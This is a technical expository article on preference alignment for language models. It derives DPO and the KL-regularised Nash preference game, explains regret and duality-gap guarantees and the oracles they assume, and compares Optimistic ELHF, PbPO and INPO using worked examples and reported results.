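# Regret guarantees and practical iterative methods in preference alignment

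## The preference game, regret and the kinds of oracle

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers first train the model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then turn to comparisons, which are often easier to collect than answers written by experts. Theorists design algorithms for this stage and prove that the regret, the cumulative shortfall of the resulting models, grows slowly. Practitioners repeatedly sample responses, compare them and fine-tune the model, in short loops that fit on existing hardware but mostly lack such a proof. Much of the gap between theory and practice exists because the proofs rely on steps that nobody can carry out exactly on a large model.

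In this literature, a policy is a language model treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training. The labeller is the person, or the model used in place of a person, that judges which response is better.

### From pairwise labels to DPO

A label records one choice between two responses to the same prompt. The usual way to learn from such choices is to assume a scalar reward r(x, y) behind them. The Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, turns rewards into win probabilities:

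P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A reward difference of 0 gives an even chance, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way. The older training recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first estimates r from the labels by maximum likelihood and then searches for the policy that maximises

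E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two policies agree. A smaller weight β on this penalty lets the trained policy move further from π_ref. The penalty is included because the estimated reward is reliable only near the responses used to estimate it, and because without the penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

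Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the exact solution of the objective above. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into minimising the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β. Now define

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

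In these terms, we minimise KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x), averaged over prompts. Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π = π_r, so π_r is the optimal policy.

As it stands the formula is useless for training, since Z(x) sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, that is 10^500 terms. DPO gets round this by reading the formula backwards, as an expression for the reward:

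r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it drops out. Putting a trainable policy π in place of π_r and taking the negative log-likelihood of the labels gives the DPO loss, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other:

−log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ).

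The cancellation reflects a limit of the labels, since comparisons, however many, cannot determine a part of the reward that depends only on the prompt. Adding any such function to the reward changes neither the win probabilities nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of rewards differing only by such a function has exactly one member of the form β log(π / π_ref), provided π_ref gives every response positive probability. DPO therefore covers exactly the rewards that the Bradley–Terry model covers.

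The DPO loss raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method at the time.

The original DPO trains once on a fixed set of comparisons. Iterative versions draw new responses from the current policy in each round, send them to the labeller and retrain. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this loop can miss a good response for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β, even when a reward exists.

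### Preferences that no reward fits

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that we will use throughout. It has one prompt and three possible responses. Response a always beats b, b always beats c, and a ties with c. Each entry below is the probability that the row's response beats the column's.

| | against a | against b | against c |
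|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| c | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

No scalar reward produces this table. Since a beats b and b beats c, a would need a higher reward than b, and b a higher reward than c. That would make a's reward higher than c's, so a would beat c more than half the time, which it does not. Making the wins probable instead of certain does not help, because under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply along a chain. If a beat b 90% of the time and b beat c 90% of the time, a would have to beat c at odds of 81 to 1.

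Fitting a reward anyway gives a definite but bad answer. If each pair is compared equally often, the maximum-likelihood Bradley–Terry model gives a 68% chance that a beats b, a 68% chance that b beats c, and an 82% chance that a beats c. The last prediction is the furthest from 50%, although a and c are the one pair on which the labeller is indifferent.

Researchers have not settled how far real preferences depart from what a reward function can represent. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, cite work on intransitive choice from 1954 and 1969. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, note that fitted Bradley–Terry models predict human labels with only about 70% accuracy. That figure is weak evidence of a departure, because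 people disagree about many pairs and no model, with or without a reward, can predict which rater happened to answer. In Rafailov and colleagues' human study, raters agreed with one another on 65% of the comparisons between DPO and PPO summaries.

The better argument concerns populations. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes three groups of people and three responses. The first group always prefers y2 to y1, the second always prefers y1 to y3, the third always prefers y3 to y2, and each group is indifferent about the remaining pairs. No group has cyclic preferences, but if the groups are of equal size, the population does: y2 beats y1, y1 beats y3, and y3 beats y2, each in two thirds of comparisons. A reward-maximising policy picks y1 every time if the first group is slightly smaller than the others, but switches entirely to y2 if that group is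 slightly larger. In most real datasets the labels are an average over people, so cycles can arise this way even if every rater is rational.

General preferences are win probabilities that are not assumed to come from a reward. The only requirement is that P(y ≻ y′ | x) and P(y′ ≻ y | x) add up to one.

### The game and its Nash policy

Without a reward there is no obvious "best" response, but there is still a sensible target: a policy that no other policy beats. Write P(π1 ≻ π2) for the probability that a response from π1 beats a response from π2, averaged over prompts. The KL-regularised game pits two policies against each other with the payoff

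J(π1, π2) = P(π1 ≻ π2) − β KL(π1 ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π2 ‖ π_ref).

The first player maximizes J and the second minimizes it. Each incurs a penalty for deviating from the reference policy. (Ye and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, write the penalty weight as 1/η instead of β.) A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. The game is symmetric, J(π1, π2) = 1 − J(π2, π1), and both players use the same policy, π_Nash, at equilibrium. This policy scores 1/2 against itself and at least 1/2 against every other policy.

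*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty also makes the equilibrium unique, because the KL terms make J strictly concave in the first policy and strictly convex in the second. Without these terms (β = 0), the a, b, c game has more than one equilibrium. The policy that always answers a is an equilibrium, and so is any mixture of a and c that gives a at least half of the probability.

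For a fixed opponent the DPO derivation carries over, with the win rate against that opponent in the place of the reward. At equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, which gives

π_Nash(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(P(y ≻ π_Nash | x) / β).

The unknown policy now appears on both sides of the equation, so we have to solve for it, which takes a few lines of root-finding for three responses. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the solution of the a, b, c game gives about 63% to a, 8% to b and 29% to c. c gets more than b even though b always beats c and any fitted reward ranks b higher. This is because c loses only to b, and b is rare because it loses badly to a. How good a response is depends on what the opponent plays, and a scalar score leaves that out.

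### Duality gap and regret

The duality gap measures how far a policy π is from equilibrium:

gap(π) = max over π1 of J(π1, π) − min over π2 of J(π, π2).

By symmetry, the two terms are equally far from 1/2, so the gap is twice the amount by which the best opponent's score exceeds 1/2. It is zero only at the Nash policy. In the a, b, c game with the same uniform reference and β = 0.1, the uniform policy's best opponent puts about 82% on a, 15% on b and 3% on c. That opponent scores J = 0.577, so the gap is 0.154. Lee and colleagues measure from 1/2 and would report half that, 0.077.

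Regret applies to a whole run of training. If an algorithm produces policies π_0, …, π_(T−1) over T rounds, Nan and colleagues define

Reg_T = max over π of Σ_t ( J(π, π_(t−1)) − 1/2 ).

Regret is how much more the best single policy, chosen in hindsight and played in every round, would have gained than the policies actually played. If a bound on regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average regret per round goes to zero.

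Low regret yields an approximate Nash policy through a short argument. Take the uniform mixture of the iterates, the policy that picks one of the T policies at random and answers with it. For any fixed π, the payoff J(π, ·) is convex in the opponent, because the win rate is linear in the opponent's probabilities and the KL term is convex. So π scores no more against the mixture than it scored on average against the iterates. Taking the best π on both sides gives

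gap(mixture) ≤ 2 Reg_T / T.

The gap of the mixture is at most twice the average regret, but this bound need not hold for any single iterate. Suppose an algorithm facing the three-group population above, with a negligible KL penalty, answers y1 in the first round, y2 in the second, y3 in the third, and then repeats. Every fixed response wins half the time on average over a full cycle, so the regret is zero and the mixture is exactly the Nash policy. But each iterate alone loses to some response two thirds of the time and has a gap of 1/3. Using the mixture also requires keeping all T models in memory, which Munos and colleagues give as a reason to prefer an algorithm whose last policy converges.

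Lee and colleagues use a stricter definition of regret. They sum the gaps over all rounds, where each gap is that round's policy's distance from equilibrium, measured against the best opponent for that policy. Under this definition, the rotating algorithm incurs a regret of 1/6 in every round. Reg_T is at most half the sum of the gaps, so a bound on the sum also bounds Reg_T, but a bound on Reg_T does not bound the sum. Claims of "√T regret" in two papers may therefore refer to different guarantees.

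If regret grows like √T, average regret falls like 1/√T; if it grows like log T, the average falls like (log T)/T. With all constants set to one, reaching an average of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds in the first case and about 650 in the second. But the actual constants are not one, and some contain a factor like e^(1/β). At β = 0.05, the smallest value that Rafailov and colleagues tried in their sentiment experiment, that factor is about 485 million. Such an algorithm can have an excellent rate in T and still be impractical at the small β that lets a model move away from its reference policy.

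### What a guarantee costs

A regret bound mainly describes how many rounds of feedback suffice. Feasibility also depends on the computation per round and on the subroutines that the proof takes for granted. T counts rounds, and a round may use more than one label. Lee and colleagues use one label per round, while the batches in the main algorithm of Nan and colleagues grow as training goes on.

One of these quantities can improve without the others. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) reports regret of order log T under general preferences for an algorithm that acts directly on its current estimates. The algorithm matches earlier label counts for the Bradley–Terry case and needs less computation, because it doesn't construct the confidence bounds that earlier algorithms required. But Nan and colleagues observe that greedy sampling, like every other existing algorithm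 with logarithmic regret for the preference game, still relies on a subroutine that solves a game exactly in each round.

Theorists call an assumed subroutine an oracle. Many papers also use the word for the labeller, although labellers are available in practice. A labeller takes a prompt and two responses and returns one choice, a single random draw from the win probability. For language models, the labeller is usually a human rater or a stronger model prompted to choose. Nan and colleagues use a reward model with 8 billion parameters. A reward model compares responses by a scalar score, so its preferences cannot form a cycle.

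An explicit preference model estimates the labeller's preferences. It takes the same inputs as the labeller but returns a probability, and once trained, it can be used for any number of comparisons without new labels. Munos and colleagues suggest prompting a language model to say which of two answers it prefers, then refining it on human comparisons. Ye and colleagues trained such models from Gemma-2B and LLaMA3-8B. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test set of comparisons, these models reached 80.7% and 94.8% accuracy, against 74.2% and 87.8% for Bradley–Terry reward models built from the same starting points and data. The differences were small in the chat and safety categories. Explicit preference models can therefore be built, but they add a second large model to train and store. The theory requires more than an accurate model. It assumes that the true win probabilities lie within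 the class of candidate models, and some algorithms search over every candidate consistent with the data.

An optimisation oracle returns the exact minimiser or maximiser of one objective. For a language model, it would take a dataset and the DPO loss and return the policy with the lowest loss that any setting of the weights can achieve. Laboratories already perform the same sort of task when they fine-tune with gradient descent, but gradient descent does not guarantee that the result is the exact minimiser.

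A minimax oracle solves a game between two policies. In Ye and colleagues' version, it takes a preference function P and a reference policy, and returns the policy π1 with the highest worst-case regularised payoff over all opposing policies π2. Doing this literally with language models would mean searching over candidates for π1 and, for each one, training a second model to exploit it as well as any model could. The best opponent has a closed form like that of π_r, but computing its payoff exactly requires the sum over all responses that DPO was designed to avoid.

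The distinction between a minimax oracle and repeated optimisation is less sharp than it looks from the definitions. If the preference function is known, a sequence of ordinary policy updates can approach the Nash policy, and Nan and colleagues note that most analyses of preference games study this case. But each call to the oracle then becomes a training procedure, repeated in every round, with errors that a theorem about exact answers does not cover. Xie and colleagues class the method of Ye and colleagues among those that nobody can feasibly implement as written. Ye and colleagues reply in effect that a reasonable approximation can still guide practice, which may be true, but the proof does not apply to the approximation.

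An optimisation oracle is also an idealisation, so a method that needs nothing stronger still has a gap between its theorem and its code. This gap is smaller than the one a stronger oracle leaves, and ordinary fine-tuning already has it. The open question is which regret guarantees still hold without a minimax oracle or an explicit preference model, when an algorithm has only a labeller and the means to train one policy at a time.

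## A guaranteed algorithm that needs a minimax oracle

Ye and colleagues designed Optimistic Equilibrium Learning from Human Feedback (Optimistic ELHF), an algorithm for the KL-regularised preference game that provably finds a policy no opponent beats by more than a chosen margin. In each round it fits an explicit preference model to the labels, solves the resulting game exactly, and uses a second policy to choose what to compare next. Nan and colleagues report that it has regret of order √T and no exponential dependence on 1/β, which makes it the benchmark for simpler methods.

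### Why the learner has to try bad responses

A learner can safely drop a response that the labels show is bad when maximising a reward, but not when playing a game. In the a, b, c example, if the labels so far compare a with b and a with c but not b with c, the fitted model assigns probability 1/2 to b beating c. Always answering c then ties with everything in the fitted game and is an equilibrium when the KL penalty is negligible, but in the true game b beats c every time.

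If a reward existed, the missing comparison would not matter, because b loses to a and a ties with c, so b must lose to c. Without a reward, only comparing b with c reveals the weakness of c, and a policy trained to win is unlikely to produce b. The learner must therefore evaluate its policy against opponents that may play responses the policy would never sample.

Ye and colleagues also analyse learning from a fixed dataset, where the same problem appears as a coverage requirement. Their bound depends on how well the data cover the Nash policy paired with the worst opponent in the whole policy class, and they doubt that any realistic dataset covers this well enough. They cite an earlier training run in which the average ratio π / π_ref passed e^25, about 72 billion. They also measured a KL divergence of 456 between two of Google's open Gemma models, one of which they had considered using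 to generate training responses for the other. They therefore turn to collecting new labels during training.

### One round of the algorithm

The learner starts with a class 𝒫 of candidate preference functions, each of which assigns a win probability to every pair of responses. Round t has four steps.

1. Fit. Choose the candidate P̂_t under which the labels collected so far are most probable.
2. Solve. Compute π_t, the exact Nash policy of the regularised game in which P̂_t replaces the true win probabilities. This step calls the minimax oracle.
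3. Explore. Choose the explorer e_t (Ye and colleagues say "enhancer") as the opponent against which the win rate of π_t is most uncertain.
4. Label. Draw m prompts, answer each once with π_t and once with e_t, and send the pairs to the labeller.

For the third step we need a measure of uncertainty. For two policies π and π′, define

U_t(π, π′) = max over P in 𝒫 of |P(π ≻ π′) − P̂_t(π ≻ π′)| / √(λ + E_t(P)).

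Here E_t(P) is the squared difference between P and P̂_t on the pairs already labelled, averaged within each past round and summed over rounds. The constant λ is small and positive. The ratio is large when some candidate matches the fitted model on the labelled pairs but differs from it on π against π′. In the example, candidates that match the past labels can still give b any probability between 0 and 1 of beating c. So if π_t always answers c, the explorer plays b. After m labels, the fitted model predicts that b beats c, and the next Nash policy moves away from c.

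The word "optimistic" in the name is a little misleading, because π_t acts on the best current estimate and only e_t explores. The explorer may be a poor policy, since the theory requires only that its comparisons be informative. Ye and colleagues also give a version that restricts the explorer to policies near π_t, where the permitted KL distance grows with the uncertainty. With high probability, this smaller set still contains the true best opponent. If the log-ratios between policies and the reference are bounded, the explorer then also approaches the Nash policy, with an error of order √ε compared with ε for the main policy.

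### The eluder coefficient

The algorithm would explore forever if its uncertainty never shrank. The eluder coefficient d(𝒫, λ, T) measures how long the uncertainty can last. It is the maximum, over all sequences of policy pairs, of the sum of min(1, U_t²) over T rounds. Roughly, it counts how many times a learner can still be uncertain about a new comparison after seeing the earlier ones.

Suppose three responses have three unrelated pairwise win probabilities, and each round compares one pair. U_t² is about 1/n for a pair compared in n earlier rounds, and we count it as 1 for a new pair. Over 30 rounds of cycling through the pairs, each pair contributes 1 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9, or about 3.8, for a total of 11.5. Over 300 rounds the total is only 18.5, so the average surprise per round falls from 0.38 to 0.06.

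Now suppose that the learner knows that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a with one common probability p. Any comparison then informs the learner about every pair, and the total over 30 rounds is 5.0. (The definition also allows randomised policies, which raises these totals somewhat, but they still grow like the number of unknowns times a logarithm.)

So the coefficient depends on how much the candidates let us infer about one comparison from another. With K unrelated responses, it grows with the number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2, which is impractically large for text. But for a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is linear in d known features, Ye and colleagues show that the coefficient grows like d log T regardless of the number of responses, though with a factor exponential in the bound on the reward.

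### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that 𝒫 is finite and contains the true preference function P*. Fix an error ε and a failure probability δ. Let T be the smallest number of rounds with T ≥ 2 d(𝒫, λ, T), and collect

m = 18 T log(2T|𝒫|/δ) / ε²

labels per round. Then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a round in which π_t scores at least 1/2 − ε against every opponent. By symmetry its duality gap is at most 2ε.

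The proof takes five lines. In it, o_t is the true best opponent of π_t, and Ĵ_t is the payoff under the fitted model.

1. For every opponent π′, the error of the fitted win rate P̂_t(π_t ≻ π′) is at most w U_t(π_t, π′), where the batch size makes w smaller than ε/2. This line needs the exact maximum-likelihood fit and the assumption that P* is in 𝒫.
2. Ĵ_t(π_t, o_t) ≥ 1/2, because π_t is a Nash policy of the fitted game. This line needs the minimax oracle.
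3. Therefore J(π_t, o_t) ≥ 1/2 − w U_t(π_t, o_t), since the KL terms in J and Ĵ_t are identical.
4. U_t(π_t, o_t) ≤ U_t(π_t, e_t), because the explorer maximises the uncertainty exactly. The learner never has to find o_t.
5. The squares of U_t(π_t, e_t), capped at 1, add up to at most d(𝒫, λ, T), which is at most T/2. In some round the square is therefore at most 1/2, up to sampling error, and in that round the shortfall is below ε.

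Neither T nor m contains β, so the exponential dependence on 1/β is absent. This is because line 4 lets the explorer directly select a response that the reference policy almost never produces, instead of waiting for it to appear in samples.

As stated, this claim covers one round and is not a regret bound. Ye and colleagues pick the final policy with a validation set, but the proof also suggests keeping the policy from the round in which the explorer found the least uncertainty. To get a regret bound, we can use one label per round and add up line 3 over all rounds. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is of order √(T · d(𝒫, λ, T) · log|𝒫|), ignoring further logarithms. This is the √T rate that Nan and colleagues quote. It counts only the main policy's regret, although the explorer's responses also need labels.

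The theorem is more useful for showing how the label requirement scales than for setting a label budget, because its constants are so large. With T = 20, a million candidates, δ = 5% and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 738,000 labels per round and almost 15 million in total. If we count every setting of 8 billion 16-bit weights as a separate candidate, log|𝒫| alone is about 9 × 10^10. Ye and colleagues note that covering arguments extend the result to infinite classes, and these may give smaller numbers.

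### Earlier confidence-set methods

The approach comes from earlier work in reinforcement learning, in which the learner keeps a confidence set, meaning all the models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, and explores by acting as if the most favourable model in the set were true. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) applied this to preferences between whole trajectories, at a time when theory covered only problems small enough to write out as a table. Its algorithm estimates a model by regression and finds exploratory policies by solving an optimistic planning problem. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) treats preferences with no underlying reward. It reduces the search for an unbeaten policy to finding a Nash equilibrium in a multi-step game, and uses optimistic maximum likelihood when the preference depends on the whole trajectory. It concludes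 that learning from preferences is not much more complex than ordinary reinforcement learning, but leaves open whether the general case can be reduced to a single-player problem. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) already pairs a main policy with an uncertainty-maximising explorer and gives a √T regret bound for the case where a reward exists. Ye and colleagues extended that design to the regularised game, where no reward need exist.

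### Why nobody can run the steps as written

The fit is the least troublesome step, since ordinary training already approximates it.

The Nash solution is harder. It requires training a best opponent for every candidate policy, and J is concave in one policy and convex in the other only as a function of their probabilities, not of the network weights that the learner controls. The proof still works with an approximate solution. If π_t scores at least 1/2 − s against every opponent in the fitted game, then s is added to the final error. But nobody can measure s without searching over all opponents, so nobody can certify that it is small.

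Exploration has the worst structure of the three. For each candidate explorer, we have to find a preference model that agrees with P̂_t on every past label and disagrees with it as much as possible about the new pair. With neural networks, this means training one network to disagree with another under a constraint, inside a search over a third. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty has no closed form for general neural networks. A local optimum is harmful here too, because line 4 fails if the explorer misses the direction of the best opponent.

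A flexible network may also be able to change its prediction on almost any unseen pair without changing its past predictions. Every unseen pair then looks about equally uncertain, the explorer's choice carries little information, and the eluder coefficient approaches the count for unrelated responses. Ye and colleagues work out the linear case in detail, but it is not known how closely a large preference model resembles it.

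Nan and colleagues consider this algorithm hard to implement at the scale of language models, along with those of Chen and colleagues and of *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*. Their ENPO keeps an adversarial explorer but drops the minimax oracle and the explicit preference model. Their BENPO requires additional oracles but achieves logarithmic regret.

### What Ye and colleagues ran instead

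For the experiments, Ye and colleagues replaced both hard steps. In place of the minimax oracle they used self-play IPO, a relative of DPO. The current policy generates pairs of responses, the fitted preference model picks a winner y⁺ and a loser y⁻, and training minimises the square of

log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)) − 1/(2β).

If the minimisation is exact, the difference in log-ratios between any two responses equals the difference in their win rates against π, divided by β. This equation defines the Nash policy. In practice, the loss did not converge properly until the log-probabilities were averaged over response length. That change is reasonable engineering, but the Nash policy of the original game no longer minimises the averaged loss.

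Rejection sampling replaced the theoretical explorer. The main policy generates four responses to a prompt, a small tournament picks the best, and the winner serves as the explorer's response. This selects for quality and ignores uncertainty. It also keeps the explorer close to the main policy. When a reward ranks the samples, the KL divergence for best-of-four is at most log 4 − 3/4, about 0.64. A response that the main policy produces once in a million samples will appear among four draws with probability at most four in a million, so the practical explorer cannot explore as the theoretical one is meant to.

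The experiments started from Zephyr-SFT-7B, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, and used 60,000 training prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection. The labeller was an 8-billion-parameter preference model trained on about 700,000 comparisons. Each of the three rounds retrained the fitted preference model on all the data and restarted the policy from the initial checkpoint. As judged by the labeller, the final model beat offline IPO, trained once on a fixed dataset, on 78% of 3,000 test prompts, while offline DPO beat offline IPO on 41%. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares answers with its own, the final model's win rate was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for offline IPO, 9.3% for offline DPO and 4.6% for the starting model.

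The 78% comes from the same model that supplied the training labels, so the GPT-4 figure, which shows a large gain, is more independent evidence. The cause of the gain is unclear because the online method had fresh responses and more labels than either baseline, and the comparison includes neither iterative DPO nor a version without the explorer. The result supports collecting data in rounds, which practitioners were already doing, but it does not show how much the game or the exploration contributed.

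### PbPO, with a reward model inside a confidence set

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) also uses a max-min problem, but the players in its method, PbPO, are the policy and a reward model. PbPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which excludes cyclic preferences, and a reward that is linear in d known features of the response.

Each round has two steps. An explorer first picks responses whose features differ from those of the previous policy in directions that past comparisons have covered poorly, and the labeller judges one pair. The learner then forms the confidence set R_k, containing every reward function under which the labels are nearly as probable as under the best fit, and computes

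π_k = the policy π that maximises the minimum over r in R_k of [ J(π, r) − J(π_(k−1), r) ].

Here J(π, r) is the expected reward without a KL penalty. The algorithm chooses the new policy with the largest worst-case improvement over its predecessor across the plausible rewards. This choice is pessimistic, and the second policy again does most of the exploring.

The proof, in the extended version *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025), has much the same structure as the one for Optimistic ELHF. With high probability the true reward lies in R_k, so the true improvement is at least the guaranteed improvement. Because the max-min problem is solved exactly, the best policy cannot have a larger guaranteed improvement than π_k. The remaining regret is at most the uncertainty about the best policy, which is at most the explorer's uncertainty. A standard lemma for linear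 models then limits the total uncertainty over K rounds to about d log K, a bound that plays the role of the eluder coefficient.

The resulting regret is of order κ d √K, up to logarithmic factors, and Jia proves that no algorithm can do better than order d √K. When the reward is a sum of H per-token scores, the upper bound is κ d H^(3/2) √K and the lower bound is d H √K. Jia calls these bounds nearly optimal, which is fair only if we treat κ as a constant. But κ is the largest value of 1/σ′(z) over the possible reward differences z, and it grows exponentially with the reward range. If differences can reach 6, κ is about 405. The number of labels needed for a given accuracy scales with κ², so κ alone multiplies that number by more than 160,000.

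With linear rewards, the inner minimization is convex, but the outer maximization is still over language models, and Jia describes the exact problem as generally intractable with neural networks. The practical version replaces the hard limit on the confidence set with a penalty. Training alternates between gradient steps on the reward model, which reduce the policy's estimated improvement while keeping the observed labels probable, and gradient steps on the policy, which increase that improvement. The reward model is a linear layer on top of a frozen language model. This matches the linear form that the theory assumes, though the true reward may not be linear in those features.

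Jia trained LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B for 300 rounds of 32 comparisons each, 9,600 in total, with GPT-4 as the labeller. The table shows accuracy averaged over five tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 48.4 | 63.6 |
| DPO, fixed data | 49.7 | 65.9 |
| Online DPO | 50.8 | 67.2 |
| Online PPO | 49.9 | 67.6 |
| PbPO, one reward per response | 57.1 | 71.8 |
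| PbPO, rewards per token | 57.6 | 72.4 |

PbPO beats the best online baseline by roughly seven points on the first model and five on the second. But on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the better PbPO variant scored 68.0 with Qwen2-7B, slightly below the 68.2 of a method that trains on the best of ten samples. PbPO also trains an additional explorer in every round, so methods run for the same number of rounds do not use the same amount of computation.

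The ablations are more useful here than the averages. Removing the explorer reduced accuracy, but replacing the max-min step with the usual method of fitting a reward model and then optimising against it reduced accuracy considerably more. So even solving the max-min problem roughly appears to help in practice. However, test accuracy does not measure regret, and the bound applies to the exact solution, which Jia did not compute.

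## INPO, a simple iterative method without a regret bound

Iterative Nash Policy Optimisation (INPO) seeks the same Nash policy as Optimistic ELHF without solving a game. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, the labeller picks a winner from each pair, and one fine-tuning run with a square loss produces the next policy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, derive the loss from mirror descent, a standard method for learning to play games. They prove that exact mirror descent approaches the Nash policy when the learner knows every win rate, but this result does not bound the regret of an algorithm that has to learn the win rates from labels.

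### The mirror descent update

The simplest form of self-play replaces the current policy π_t with its best response, the policy with the highest payoff against π_t. Leaving out the prompt, this best response is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/β). Zhang and colleagues note that this greedy rule can incur regret proportional to the number of rounds. It can also fail to converge. In the a, b, c game with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the probability of response a is 82%, 82%, 51% and 39% in the first four rounds, then returns to 82% and keeps moving above and below the Nash policy's 63%. With a stronger penalty, β = 0.2, the rule converges. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that the rule converges at a geometric rate when a certain norm of the preference function is below 1.

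Mirror descent takes smaller steps. It chooses π_(t+1) as the policy π that maximises

η Σ_y π(y) [ P(y ≻ π_t) − β log(π_t(y) / π_ref(y)) ] − KL(π ‖ π_t).

The bracket measures how much the payoff rises when the policy shifts probability towards y, and the KL term keeps the new policy close to the old one. The step size η controls the balance. (Zhang and colleagues write τ for β and use η for the inverse of the step size.)

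This is the objective from the DPO derivation with π_t in place of the reference policy and the bracket in place of the reward, so it has the same kind of solution:

π_(t+1)(y) = π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) π_ref(y)^(ηβ) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t.

The update raises the probability of responses that often beat the current policy, and it pulls the new policy toward the reference policy with weight ηβ. If η = 1/β, the update no longer depends on the old policy and becomes the greedy rule. With η = 1 in the game above, mirror descent reaches about 67% for a, 6% for b and 27% for c after 20 rounds, and keeps approaching the Nash policy's 63%, 8% and 29%.

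As an example of a single step, suppose the reference policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. INPO starts from the reference policy, so the two powers in the formula combine into π_ref and β has no effect on the first step. Against this policy, a wins 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8 of its comparisons. With η = 1, the update is as follows.

| Response | Old probability | Win rate | e^(win rate) | Product | New probability |
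|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.226 | 0.445 | 0.265 |
| b | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.989 | 0.589 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.221 | 0.244 | 0.146 |

The products sum to Z = 1.679, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. Although b wins exactly half of its comparisons, its probability falls slightly because its factor, 1.649, is less than Z.

### A loss that needs one label per pair

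As in DPO, the intractable sum Z_t cancels when we compare two responses. For any candidate policy π, define

g(y) = log π(y) − ηβ log π_ref(y) − (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y), and h(y, y′) = g(y) − g(y′).

A fine-tuning program can compute h from the probabilities that three models assign to the two responses. At the exact update, h(y, y′) equals η times the difference between the win rates of y and y′ against π_t. Zhang and colleagues prove that only one policy satisfies this for every pair. In the worked step, h(a, b) is log(0.265/0.589) − log(0.2/0.6), or 0.3. This equals the difference between the win rates, 0.8 and 0.5.

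We could therefore train π by minimising the squared distance between h and the difference in win rates. But estimating win rates is expensive. A single response needs about 2,500 comparisons before the standard error of its win rate falls to one percentage point. INPO replaces the difference with a constant and minimises the average of

( h(y⁺, y⁻) − η/2 )²,

where y⁺ is the response that the labeller preferred and y⁻ the other.

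One label on one pair gives little information about how either response does against the whole policy, but minimizing the loss over all pairs recovers the difference in their win rates. In the worked example, a and c each beat the other half the time, yet the correct value of h(a, c) is 0.6. If both responses are sampled from π_t, the pairs (a, b) and (b, c) each appear three times as often as (a, c). The labels give targets of 0.5 for h(a, b) and h(b, c), and 0 for h(a, c). These targets conflict because h(a, c) must equal h(a, b) + h(b, c). The least-squares compromise is h(a, b) = h(b, c) = 0.3 and h(a, c) = 0.6, which are exactly the differences in win rates.

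The general proof expands the square. Write p(y) for the win rate of y against π_t. The only term that involves both π and the target is the average of h times the target. When the target is the true difference in win rates, this average is 2η E[g(y)(p(y) − 1/2)], because p averages 1/2 over the policy's own responses. When the target is the label, its value is η/2 if y wins and −η/2 if y′ wins. Averaging over y′, which is drawn from π_t, turns the chance that y wins into p(y), so the result is again 2η E[g(y)(p(y) − 1/2)]. The two losses therefore differ only by a term that does not depend on π, and they have the same minimiser.

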